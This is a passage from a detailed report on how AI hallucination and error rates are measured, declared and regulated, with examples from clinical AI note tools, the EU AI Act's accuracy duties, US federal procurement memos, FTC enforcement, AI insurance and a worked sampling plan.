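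Asgari and colleagues emphasize that 44% of hallucinations were major, compared with 17% of omissions, and conclude that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm. That is true of a single error, but the notes left out so much that a doctor who used them without checking would have encountered far more major omissions than major hallucinations. A "severe hallucination rate" like the one Pieces advertised doesn't cover omissions, so a summary that failed to mention a drug allergy might not count toward it.

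The published totals don't show exactly how many notes had a hallucination, because one note can have several. At most, 42% had a hallucination of any kind and 19% had a major one. If the errors were independent, the figures would be about 35% and 17%, given an average of 29 sentences per note.

Other writers have quoted the 1.47% without its unit. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, says that reported hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lower figure appears to be Asgari and colleagues' per-sentence rate. If other studies in that range measured the share of summaries containing a hallucination, part of the spread comes from the choice of unit. The checklist also cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analyzed the risk to patients.

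The 1.47% is also an average across experiments, not the rate of any one product. When GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note, the doctors found 25 major hallucinations in 25 notes, which was 30% of all the major hallucinations in the study. With one of the best prompts, they found only one major hallucination. The total also seems to include 25 notes that clinicians wrote for comparison, which had slightly more hallucinations than the AI's notes but fewer omissions.

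The best results come from very small samples. One revised setup had no major omissions in 25 notes, down from 61 with an earlier version. Asgari and colleagues say that they eliminated major omissions "completely", but with so few notes, the 95% upper limit is 11%, so as many as one in nine future notes could still have one. The researchers had also been adjusting their prompts on the same kind of mock consultations, so the setup might do worse with real patients.

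### What counts as severe

The Asgari study found about 19,000 major hallucinations per 100,000 notes, while Pieces claimed less than one severe hallucination per 100,000. The two figures aren't directly comparable. The study used GPT-4, an older model, and included some prompts that worked badly, and nobody corrected the notes before the doctors graded them. "Severe" may also be a much stricter category than "major".

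Asgari and colleagues use "major" in two ways. A hallucination is major if it could change a diagnosis or treatment. On their separate scale for the harm that could follow, a major consequence is, for example, the death of one patient or severe injuries to several. A company could get a far lower error rate from the same notes by counting only errors that could kill someone. The paper's scale for how likely an error is labels everything below 1% "very low", so an error in 1 of 200 notes and an error in 1 of 100,000 would get the same label.

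Other groups use different scales. Abridge, which sells software that drafts notes from conversations between doctors and patients, separates how well the conversation supports a claim from how serious an unsupported claim is. Abridge warns in *Toward Hallucination-Free AI-Generated Clinical Notes* that some unsupported claims are more serious than others.

Severity also varies with the kind of hallucination. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* describes 19 hallucinations in a Japanese hospital's summaries. Twelve put details in the wrong context, such as by presenting an old assessment as current, and five of those were major. Six were fabrications, such as a condition the patient didn't have, and five of those were major. With only 19 cases these proportions are rough, but they suggest that two tools with the same hallucination rate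 could pose quite different risks.

### Tools that doctors already use

In recent research, the tool most similar to Pieces' product is MedAgentBrief, which drafts hospital discharge summaries. Stanford University (2026) reports that its researchers built the tool and deployed it in a 24-bed unit at Sequoia Hospital in California. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, 11 doctors tried the tool, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for ten weeks, and the study found a low potential for harm.

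The pilot covered 384 discharges, and doctors used some of the AI's text in 57% of their final notes, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026). Doctors gave detailed feedback on the safety of 100 summaries, and their main concern was missing details. Those results are encouraging for a tool whose drafts doctors review. But even if none of the 100 summaries had a severe error, the upper limit on the severe error rate would be 3%, or 3,000 times the rate Pieces advertised. At the pilot's pace, the unit would take about 150 years to discharge the 300,000 patients needed to test the advertised rate.

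The best recent figures on severity come from a larger pilot of a different kind of tool, an AI scribe that listens to clinic visits and drafts notes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 doctors used the scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024 and evaluated 356 of them. They rated each error from 0 to 5 by how much harm it could do if nobody corrected it.

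| Problem | Share of the 356 notes |
|---|---|
| Accidental omission | 18% |
| Hallucination | 11.5% |
| Accidental inclusion | 9.3% |
| Bias | 1% |
| Any error with a severity of 4 or 5 | 2.5% |

The doctors found errors with a serious or imminent risk in about nine notes, or 2.5% of those they evaluated. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 1% to 5%, so the true rate is very unlikely to be near 1 in 100,000. But the 2.5% covers every type of error, so the rate for severe hallucinations alone would be lower. The doctors evaluated less than 5% of the notes, and if they tended to choose ones that seemed unusually good or bad, the rate for all 7,545 could be different.

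Omissions were also more common than hallucinations in a study of AI summaries built into electronic health records. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 sets of comments from ten doctors. The comments were mostly positive, but when doctors reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. One hallucinated summary described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" when it was "moderate", and a doctor who trusted it might have recommended the wrong treatment.

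These rates describe drafts that doctors are supposed to correct before anyone relies on them. Pieces also said that people supervised its system, so its advertised rate might describe summaries after some correction. But *From authoring to editing*, which proposes how to train doctors to use AI scribes, points out that the published research doesn't measure whether clinicians catch the errors. Most of it measures the time they save and how burdened they feel.

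In the scribe pilot, doctors changed a median of 9% of the AI's words and left 15% of the notes unedited. If serious errors were as common in the unedited notes as in the rest, about 1 note in 270 would have gone into a patient's record unedited and with a serious error. Doctors presumably left the better drafts alone, which would make that estimate too high. But it doesn't include serious errors they overlooked in the notes they edited.

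## The EU AI Act's duty to declare accuracy

The Texas settlement requires one company to explain the accuracy figures in its advertising. From December 2, 2027, the EU's AI Act will require the makers of many more AI systems, including hiring tools, to declare how accurate their products are. But the Act lets each maker choose what to measure and how, and the European standard meant to guide that choice is still at an early stage.

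The duty applies only to high-risk systems, which either form part of certain products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, or serve a sensitive purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring or credit assessment. A system's intended purpose is the use its provider (the company that puts it on the market) designed it for, including the context and conditions described in the instructions, technical documents and sales material.

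Many products with well-known hallucination rates fall outside these rules. A general chatbot that answers questions about the news usually isn't high-risk. Annex III covers tools that help courts research the law, but not tools for law firms, so Lexis+ AI probably wouldn't have to declare its accuracy either.

### What providers have to declare

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them in the instructions for use.

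Article 13 adds that the instructions must state the accuracy that the provider has tested and that the deployer (the organization using the system) can expect. They must also describe any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect this accuracy and, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

Under Annex IV, the provider's documentation for the authorities must include the test procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, signed and dated test reports, and the overall accuracy expected for the intended purpose. The provider must also explain why its metrics suit the system. Buyers have no general right to see this documentation, so they may get the error rate without the test report that supports it.

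Recital 74, in the Act's preamble, urges providers to present their metrics clearly and without misleading statements (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 74*). Courts can use recitals to interpret the Act, but a recital doesn't create a duty by itself.

### What the Act leaves open

The Act sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't prescribe a metric, grader, sampling method or sample size. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand. This should stop them from choosing a pass mark after seeing the results, though they still set it themselves.

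An authority therefore has to judge whether a provider's choices were reasonable. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* checklist lists whether accuracy thresholds are suitable among the checks that require "a contextual assessment" rather than a yes-or-no answer.

Providers of hiring tools assess their own compliance before sale, without an outside body. Authorities can investigate later and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for smaller companies).

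Different authorities may supervise two similar hiring tools. Under the 2026 amendments described in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the EU's AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise it. If a small company sold a tool built on the same model, a national authority would supervise it, and might disagree with the AI Office about what level of accuracy is appropriate.

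Under Article 15, the Commission must "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with measurement and benchmarking bodies. This obligation is weak because the Commission can fulfill it without producing a benchmark. On accuracy, the Commission has worked mainly through the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC.

### The unfinished standards

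If a company follows a harmonized standard that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A standard on accuracy could therefore settle many of the questions that Article 15 leaves open.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asks for a standard on the accuracy of AI systems. It defines accuracy as the system's ability to perform the task it was designed for, and warns against confusing this with "statistical accuracy", which is only one possible metric. Under this definition, a system that leaves an essential fact out of a summary fails on accuracy even if every sentence in the summary is true. The standard must require providers to "select, declare, and reliably measure" their metrics and levels. It should also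 set metrics for specific kinds of system, but only "where justified".

The Commission wanted the standards by August 31, 2025. This was their status in late 2026:

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Harmonized standard since October 14, 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy of AI systems in general | Project began on August 4, 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 23282 | Evaluation of language systems | Draft, with German public comments from September 4 to November 4, 2026 |

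In February 2026, a single draft standard covered both accuracy and robustness and was about to go to the Commission for review, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation. By July, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, listed three parts in the same series, none of which covered accuracy. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from the German standards body DIN, then records a new project for a fourth part, on accuracy alone. The drafters can presumably reuse some of the earlier text, but the Commission's request expires on February 28, 2027, less than seven months after the new project began, so the Commission may well have to extend it.

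The quality management standard, EN 18286, shows how long the remaining steps can take. Its draft failed to get enough votes in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments. CEN and CENELEC adopted it in July, and it became a harmonized standard in October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. If the accuracy standard also took nine months from its first public vote, that vote would have to finish by early March 2027 for the standard to be ready when the hiring rules take effect. A company can already follow EN 18286, but doing so doesn't show that its product is accurate enough.

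The new accuracy standard is also unlikely to contain a metric for hiring tools. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page describes it as "not specific to any particular sector".

ISO/IEC 23282 is closer to what the maker of a language tool needs. The contents list in DIN's *Evaluationsmethoden für die Genauigkeit von Systemen zur Verarbeitung natürlicher Sprache* (2026) includes dozens of language tasks, many automatic metrics, methods for human evaluation, and criteria for classifying errors. But the clause on summarization takes up only about one of the 117 pages, and the requirements for test data less than a page. Neither hallucination nor faithfulness appears in any heading.

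Some of the listed metrics would be poor measures of error. ROUGE-1, for example, compares a summary with a reference text by counting the words they share. If the reference says "The applicant has a forklift license" and the summary says "The applicant has no forklift license", five of the six words match, so the summary would score 83% despite getting the important fact wrong. A provider could use a metric from an international standard and still miss the errors that matter most to applicants.

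### The new dates

The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because the standards were delayed, according to the preamble to *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its amendments took effect on July 27, 2026. The rules for Annex III systems, including hiring tools, were due to start in August 2026 and now start on December 2, 2027. The rules for AI in products covered by EU safety law start on August 2, 2028.

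The high-risk rules apply to a hiring tool put on the market before December 2, 2027 only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design stays the same. It isn't obvious whether replacing the language model inside a tool is a significant design change, although it could easily change the error rate.

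### Two declarations for one hiring tool

Suppose a small company sells CVBrief, an invented tool that summarizes job applications and states whether each applicant meets the advertised requirements. CVBrief is very likely high-risk under the Act. The company might argue that the tool only does preparatory work for a recruiter, but the Act's exemption for some preparatory tasks doesn't cover systems that profile people, and CVBrief assesses each applicant's qualifications. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) describes the draft guidelines the Commission has released on these classifications.

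The company's first draft of its accuracy declaration quotes a leaderboard:

> CVBrief uses Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which has a hallucination rate of only 3.3% on Vectara's leaderboard.

The second draft reports a test of the tool itself, with invented results:

> CVBrief summarizes applications in English and German for office and warehouse jobs. Recruiters must read the full application before rejecting anyone. The company tested version 2.4 on 1,000 applications, chosen at random from those that six customers received in spring 2027. Two recruiters compared each summary with the application, and a third settled disagreements. The test found that 4.1% of summaries contained a statement that the application didn't support (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 5.5%), and 6.2% left out information about a listed requirement (4.9% to 7.9%). In total, 2.8% had an error of either kind that could change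 whether the applicant seemed to meet a requirement (1.9% to 4.0%). This rate was 2% for the 800 applicants with EU qualifications and 6% for the 200 with qualifications from elsewhere. Errors may be more common in summaries of scanned documents. The company will repeat the test before changing the language model.

This is how the two drafts compare with the Act:

| Requirement | Leaderboard declaration | Declaration tied to purpose |
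|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the system (Article 15) | No, only of the model inside it | Yes |
| Relevant metrics (Article 15) | Doubtful, because omissions don't count | Yes, for both unsupported statements and omissions |
| Accuracy the deployer can expect (Article 13) | No | Yes, for similar applications |
| Circumstances that could change it (Article 13) | No | Yes, scanned documents |
| Performance for particular groups (Article 13, where appropriate) | No | Yes, by origin of qualifications |
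| Accuracy for the intended purpose (Annex IV) | No | Yes, with the test report in the technical file |

The leaderboard declaration should fail because Vectara's 3.3% comes from summaries of articles, not job applications, and doesn't count omissions. The company could mention the figure as background, but it would still need to test its own product.

The second declaration probably satisfies the duty to declare accuracy, but that doesn't make the accuracy itself appropriate. Serious errors are three times as common for applicants with qualifications from outside the EU, a difference too large to be due to chance alone. An authority could reasonably require the company to fix this before selling the tool. If the company had published only the 2.8% average, customers wouldn't have known about the problem.

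The company's advertising also has to match its test. If the company promises on its website that CVBrief works "for any job in any language", that promise becomes part of the intended purpose, and a test in two languages is no longer enough.

Even after a careful test, a company can choose a flattering headline rate. Suppose each summary contains 15 statements and the recruiters found 45 unsupported ones in total. The company could declare that only 0.3% of statements were unsupported (45 out of 15,000), instead of declaring that 4.1% of summaries contained at least one unsupported statement. Article 15 doesn't specify which rate to use. An authority could object that the 0.3% figure is unclear or misleading, but it would have to rely on the general requirement for clear instructions.

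### What the model's developer has to document

CVBrief's maker didn't build the language model, so it might hope to rely on the developer's evaluations. Developers of general-purpose models have had documentation duties since August 2, 2025, but they have until August 2, 2027 for models that were already on the market at that time, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

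Article 53 requires developers to document their testing and evaluation results, but they have to give this documentation to the authorities only on request. Companies that build on the model receive separate information, which must help them understand the model's capabilities and limitations. Its minimum contents, listed in Annex XII, include the model's intended tasks, its input formats and the origin of its training data, but not evaluation results. Many developers publish some results anyway, as OpenAI does in its system cards.

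Developers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must document their evaluation methods and results in more detail. Under the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, they report these evaluations to the AI Office. The Code requires rigorous testing but concentrates on dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, so even a full report might not cover whether the model can read a résumé correctly.

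A company like CVBrief's maker could get more through Article 25. The provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Digital Omnibus also made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. CVBrief's maker could ask for error rates on similar documents, the test settings, and notice before the model changes. A small company may still have little bargaining power with Google, and this duty takes effect only when the other high-risk rules do.

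Developers of free and open-source models that don't pose systemic risk are exempt from the documentation duties in Article 53. Article 25 also exempts open-source tools from its requirement for a written agreement, but that exemption expressly excludes general-purpose models. Read literally, Article 25 requires a company that downloads an open general-purpose model for a hiring tool to have a written agreement with a developer it may never have contacted.

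The developer's results could help CVBrief's maker choose a model and decide what to test, but they can't replace the maker's own test, because the developer hasn't seen CVBrief's instructions, its customers' job requirements or the applications it summarizes.

### Should the EU require a common metric?

A common metric would make declarations easier to compare. An employer can't tell which tool is better if CVBrief's error rate is 4.1% of summaries and a rival's is 0.3% of statements. Authorities could also more easily decide what level of accuracy is appropriate if providers of similar products reported the same measure. The Commission makes the related point in its standardization request that harmonized standards help companies compete on equal terms.

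No single metric could work for every high-risk system. The category includes software that scores loan applicants and software that identifies faces, and a metric for summaries would suit neither. According to the request, standards can't always consider each intended purpose, so they should offer a range of options that companies can assess for their own systems. A provider that knows its customers may also choose a more useful measure than a committee would. And a metric written into a standard could stay there long after better ones exist, as with ROUGE, which dates from 2004 and is still in the 2026 draft.

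The case for a common metric is much stronger within a narrow category. Tools that summarize job applications all do similar work, and the same kinds of error can keep applicants from getting interviews. The Commission's request already allows metrics for specific systems, so the EU could require a common metric for these tools without imposing it on credit scoring. For other systems, a common format would solve part of the problem by requiring every declaration to state the unit, denominator, sample and grader.

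Even for hiring tools, the EU would need to require at least two error rates. If it required only the share of summaries with unsupported statements, a company could lower that share by making the summaries shorter, and more applicants might lose interviews because the tool left out their qualifications.

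## Accuracy figures in US federal purchasing, enforcement and insurance

The EU requires companies that make high-risk AI systems to declare their systems' accuracy, while the US federal government deals with accuracy largely as a buyer. Federal agencies must, as far as practicable, test an AI system before they buy it. They must also ask vendors of language models for documents that often contain benchmark scores. Under the two main purchasing memos, each agency decides what error rate is acceptable.

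Both memos come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend and manage.

### Testing with the agency's own data

The first memo, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22; Vought, 2025), covers contracts that agencies have put out for bids since September 30, 2025, and older contracts when agencies renew them. It exempts intelligence agencies, national security systems, and common commercial products that include some AI, such as word processors.

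When agencies compare proposals, they must "to the greatest extent practicable, test proposed solutions". Where possible, they should also ask for demonstrations in conditions close to real use, including on a network like their own. The contract must let the agency monitor performance regularly after the purchase, for example every three or six months.

When an agency runs its own evaluations, it must use data it has defined. The vendor should have no access to the data, and the data should be as close as possible to what the system will handle in real use. An office that wants summaries of benefit claims would therefore test the tool on benefit claims, including badly scanned ones.

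The memo also gives agencies the easier option of letting the vendor do the testing, as long as they monitor it closely and, if practicable, get results detailed enough to verify or reproduce. An agency without the staff to read a few thousand summaries could easily end up relying on the vendor's figure.

M-25-22 encourages agencies to require vendors to meet performance standards before releasing a new version, or to return to the old version if the new one falls short. It also allows payments tied to performance, but warns agencies to check that the metric reflects what they want to achieve. For instance, if an agency paid a bonus for a low hallucination rate, a vendor could earn it by making the model decline more questions.

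Outsiders may have trouble finding out what error rates agencies accept. The memo protects an agency's right to share a vendor's test results internally, but doesn't require publication. It also orders a shared collection of contract language and best practices, which only the executive branch can see.

### Benchmark scores in the purchase file

The second memo, M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), carries out President Trump's order against "woke AI". It applies to language models and has two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The first requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

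An agency seeking bids for a language model must request an acceptable use policy, user guides, a way to report bad outputs, and the developer's model, system or data cards. These cards often include "model evaluation scores on LLM benchmarks", so headline rates can enter the purchase file even if they have little to do with the agency's intended use. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, reports errors on deliberately difficult conversations, not on ordinary use.

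An agency can also ask for the vendor's benchmark scores for "honesty, or accuracy when provided with ambiguous versus straightforward questions". Separate scores for the two kinds of question would be useful, because an average could hide a model that guesses whenever a question is unclear. But the memo suggests asking how tests were run only when they measure bias. For accuracy it mentions just the scores, so an agency could follow the memo and still not know the denominator, the grader or the number of questions. M-25-22 may supply some of this information, because it requires contracts to describe the vendor's testing procedures.

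Hickok (2026) criticizes M-26-04 for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The criticism is fair for this memo alone, but most agencies must also follow the testing rules in M-25-22. Under M-26-04, agencies should add the new requirements to existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and before extending a contract at the latest.

The memo tells agencies to make the relevant requirements material to payment, so they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to fix a violation. But without an agreed error rate, the agency and vendor could dispute whether a model that gets 5% of answers wrong is truthful.

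Both memos appear to be in force. Digital Policy Alert lists M-26-04 as in force, and the memo expires on December 11, 2027 unless OMB extends it. In May 2026, the OECD's policy database still listed M-25-22, which had replaced an earlier purchasing memo, and showed no sign of a successor.

### The GSA's contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that agencies across the government can use, put many of these ideas into a standard clause in 2026. The final version took effect on October 19. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), a formal rulemaking will follow, so the wording could still change.

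The clause covers some products that M-25-22 exempts. It applies to document and productivity tools if a language model is a material feature and handles government data.

The table compares GSA's first public draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), with the final clause as described in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) and *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026).

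| Subject | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful answers | Contractor makes "commercial efforts" | Contractor makes "reasonable efforts" |
| Access for the government's own benchmarks | Contractor must provide tools | Contractor must make best efforts to provide tools |
| Suspending the model | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Contractor's liability for shutdown costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, no cap | Up to 25% of the affected order |

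The government's right to run automated tests of the system as its own employees use it matters most for error rates. These tests include the instructions, documents and search tools that a developer's system card leaves out. But the contractor now only has to make best efforts to provide the means of testing, so an agency would be wise to try the connection before it signs.

Under the June draft, the government also didn't have to disclose its benchmarks, test data or methods to contractors (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). Secrecy stops a vendor from training a model on the answers, but it also stops the vendor from finding mistakes in the test. These mistakes can matter, as Google showed when it found wrong reference answers in SimpleQA. Automated tests also need an automatic grader, and a vendor could reasonably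 want proof that the grader is accurate before losing a contract over its grades. An agency could show the vendor a sample of the failed answers so it can check the test and the grader, then retire those questions so that training on them wouldn't help.

### What an agency can learn in 30 days

The clause also covers models that change after purchase. Once a contractor identifies a material change that makes outputs less truthful, it has seven days to report it. A contractor that rarely tests its system will identify few such changes, so it will rarely have to report any.

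Before replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new models side by side, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. If another company controls the old model's retirement, the contractor must pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it is available. In a current example from Zava, Anthropic told developers on September 30, 2026, that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, which left 61 days to test a replacement.

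Thirty days is short if people have to grade the answers. Suppose the old model makes a serious error in 4% of answers and the new one in 6%. If an agency checks separate random samples from the two models, the number of answers it needs from each is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates. The constants give the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. With 4% and 6%, *n* is about 1,860. At ten minutes per answer, checking both samples takes 620 hours, which would keep nearly four people busy for the whole 30 days. In a 15-day window, it would take seven or eight people.

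The agency can halve the work in the notice period by grading the old model's answers in advance. It can reduce the work further by giving both models the same prompts. If the new model repeats all of the old one's errors and adds others, about 400 prompts are enough. An agency that waits for a retirement notice before collecting prompts and training graders will probably run out of time.

### NIST on what a benchmark score means

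In early 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on AI 800-2, its draft guidance for running benchmarks. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, acknowledges that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations are "only beginning to emerge". The draft starts with defining an evaluation's purpose and choosing a benchmark to suit it, then covers running the test and reporting the results. Agencies that rely on a developer's card must instead start with a score and decide whether it fits their purpose.

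The guidance is voluntary, as researchers at Princeton University point out in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The minimum requirements in M-26-04 don't refer to it, so a vendor can apparently satisfy them with a card that gives a score but no confidence interval.

A second document, AI 800-3, covers the statistics of benchmark scores, and NIST names buyers among its intended readers. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, how well a model does on the questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, how well it would do on the wider set of questions the test represents. According to Future Ethics, NIST says evaluators often confuse the two and calculate confidence intervals with methods that don't match the kind of accuracy they report.

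Treating repeated answers to the same question as independent can make a test look much more precise than it is. Suppose testers ask a model 100 questions ten times each, and it gets 90 right every time and 10 wrong every time. Its benchmark accuracy is 90%, and running the same questions again would give exactly 90%. But the 100 questions are only a sample of those the testers could have written, so the 95% confidence interval for generalized accuracy is about 84% to 96%. Treating the 1,000 answers as independent would give 88% to 92%, which is too wide for benchmark accuracy and too narrow for generalized accuracy. Real models can come close to this pattern. In Google's test of easy questions, GPT-6.2 Astra made nearly all its errors on the same few prompts.

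NIST recommends a type of statistical model called a generalized linear mixed model, which researchers already use in biology and educational testing. In a simple version, the chance *p* that a language model answers a question correctly depends on the model's ability and on how easy the question is:

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = ability + easiness

A model with an ability of 2 will get an easy question (easiness 2) right 98% of the time, an average one (0) 88% and a hard one (−2) 50%. On a test with equal numbers of all three, it will score 79%. If the testers drop the easy questions, its score falls to 69%, although its ability hasn't changed. Estimating ability and easiness separately helps testers see whether a lower score comes from the model or from the questions.

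NIST tried the method in a simulation and on 22 leading models, using three popular benchmarks. It produced correct estimates of generalized accuracy and measured uncertainty more efficiently than methods without a statistical model of this kind. However, ExecutiveGov notes that the result depends on choosing the right statistical model. One of the benchmarks was GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Even a perfect estimate of generalized accuracy on it covers only questions of that kind, so a veterans' benefits office would still need its own test.

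NIST has also launched a program that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. M-25-22 recommends the same safeguard to agencies, but the program is starting with models that interpret images, so agencies buying text tools will have to wait.

### Workado's 98% and the FTC's 53%

Most buyers have no right to test a vendor's system, so they have to rely on the vendor's advertising. In April 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal law against deceptive advertising, took action against Workado, a company that had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said independent testing had found the tool only 53% accurate on general text.

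The FTC blamed a mismatch between the advertised use and the training data. Workado told customers it had developed the detector with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but according to the FTC, its developers had trained the underlying model to classify only academic writing. A detector could work well on academic papers and still be nearly useless to someone checking product reviews.

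The 53% is an average of the detector's accuracy on AI text and its accuracy on human text. Suppose a school checks 100 essays by students and 100 by AI. A detector that flags 96 of the AI essays but clears only 10 of the students' is right 106 times out of 200, or 53%. A detector that flags 10 of the AI essays and clears 96 of the students' also scores 53%. The first would falsely accuse 90 students, while the second would falsely accuse four but miss 90 of the AI essays.

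Accuracy also depends on how common AI writing is in the sample. If 20 of 1,000 essays are by AI, a program that labels every essay as human is 98% accurate, even though it detects none of the 20. A school therefore needs to know a detector's sensitivity and specificity on essays like those its students write.

The FTC's order, made final in August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about how well its detection products work unless the claims are accurate and the company has competent and reliable evidence for them when it makes them. Workado must also keep that evidence. As in the Texas settlement with Pieces, the company can still sell a weak product if it describes it honestly. But the FTC's order requires evidence for each claim, and a good test on academic papers wouldn't support a claim about blog posts.

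### Insurance against a drop in accuracy

Some insurers now pay when an AI system performs worse than expected, so they need an accuracy figure reliable enough to settle a claim. The German reinsurer Munich Re has offered cover since 2018 for companies that guarantee their AI's performance. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began selling policies backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London.

Armilla assesses a model before insuring it, and the policy pays for losses if the model later falls below its initial performance. A single mistake isn't enough to trigger a payment. Armilla told the *Financial Times* that the policy could pay out if the share of the time a chatbot gave correct information fell from 95% to 85%. A chatbot that was right 80% of the time from the start, and stayed there, would presumably never trigger a payment, even though it made more errors. The buyer therefore still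 has to decide whether the initial performance is good enough.

The initial measurement also has to specify the task mix. Suppose an office uses the earlier model, which gets 2% of summaries and 30% of recall questions wrong. If the office went from nine summaries per recall question to equal numbers of both, accuracy would fall from about 95% to 84%, close to the drop in Armilla's example, although nobody had changed the model. The customer could point to the extra wrong answers, and the insurer could reply that the model hadn't deteriorated. The policy could avoid this dispute by fixing a set of test questions, or by stating that it also covers changes in what people ask.

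A change of grader could cause the same kind of dispute. When Vectara replaced its grader, the measured hallucination rate of Llama 2 7B rose from 5.6% to 11.3% on what were almost certainly the same summaries. If an insurance policy had promised payment whenever fewer than 90% of summaries passed, the new grader alone would have triggered a payment.

Sample size also matters to both insurer and customer. Suppose a policy pays when measured accuracy falls below 90%, and the system's true accuracy is 92%. In a check of 100 random answers, there is about an 18% chance that the system will score below 90% and the insurer will have to pay, even though true accuracy is above the threshold. With 1,000 answers, the chance is only about 1%. A small sample can also hurt the customer, because a system whose true accuracy has dropped to 88% will sometimes score 90% or more.

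## How to estimate the error rate of one deployment

An organization that needs an error rate for its own system, perhaps for a contract or an insurance policy, can get one by grading a random sample of the answers its users receive. Suppose a benefits agency has an assistant on its website that gives 100,000 answers a month. The agency and its figures are invented. Its users ask for four kinds of help:

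| Task | Share of answers | Answers a month | Typical question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions | 70% | 70,000 | Where do I upload my pay stubs? |
| Letters | 20% | 20,000 | Why are you asking for my lease? |
| Eligibility | 8% | 8,000 | Can a full-time student get food benefits? |
| Appeals | 2% | 2,000 | How long do I have to challenge this decision? |

### Defining an error and its severity

Before anyone reads an answer, the agency has to write down what it will count as an error. An answer is wrong if it makes a false statement about the rules or the user's case, or leaves out something the user needs to act. The error rate is the share of all answers that are wrong, so an answer with several mistakes counts once. An abstention such as "please call this number" isn't an error, but the agency reports the share of abstentions alongside the error rate.

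An error is major if someone who relied on it could miss a deadline, lose benefits, or receive money they would later have to pay back. Telling someone they have 90 days to appeal when they have 30 is a major error, while giving the wrong closing time for an office is usually a minor one. The agency should settle these definitions before it reviews the errors, because afterward it may be tempted to call the embarrassing ones minor.

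### Freezing the setup and drawing the sample

The agency then records the model version, reasoning setting, instructions, search tool and document collection, and keeps them fixed while it collects a month of answers. The search tool is easy to forget, but Ganesh and colleagues found that giving a model retrieved documents can add a new source of inconsistency even while reducing hallucinations overall, because the search is sensitive to how the prompt is worded. Since asking a question again can produce a different answer, graders should read the one the user received.

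Next, software sorts the month's answers by task and picks 400 from each, a method called stratified sampling. One easy way is to start at a random point and take every 175th answer about directions, every 50th about letters, every 20th about eligibility and every fifth about appeals. Sorting mistakes, such as filing some appeals questions under letters, don't invalidate the overall estimate as long as the agency uses the same sorting to calculate the shares and draw the samples.

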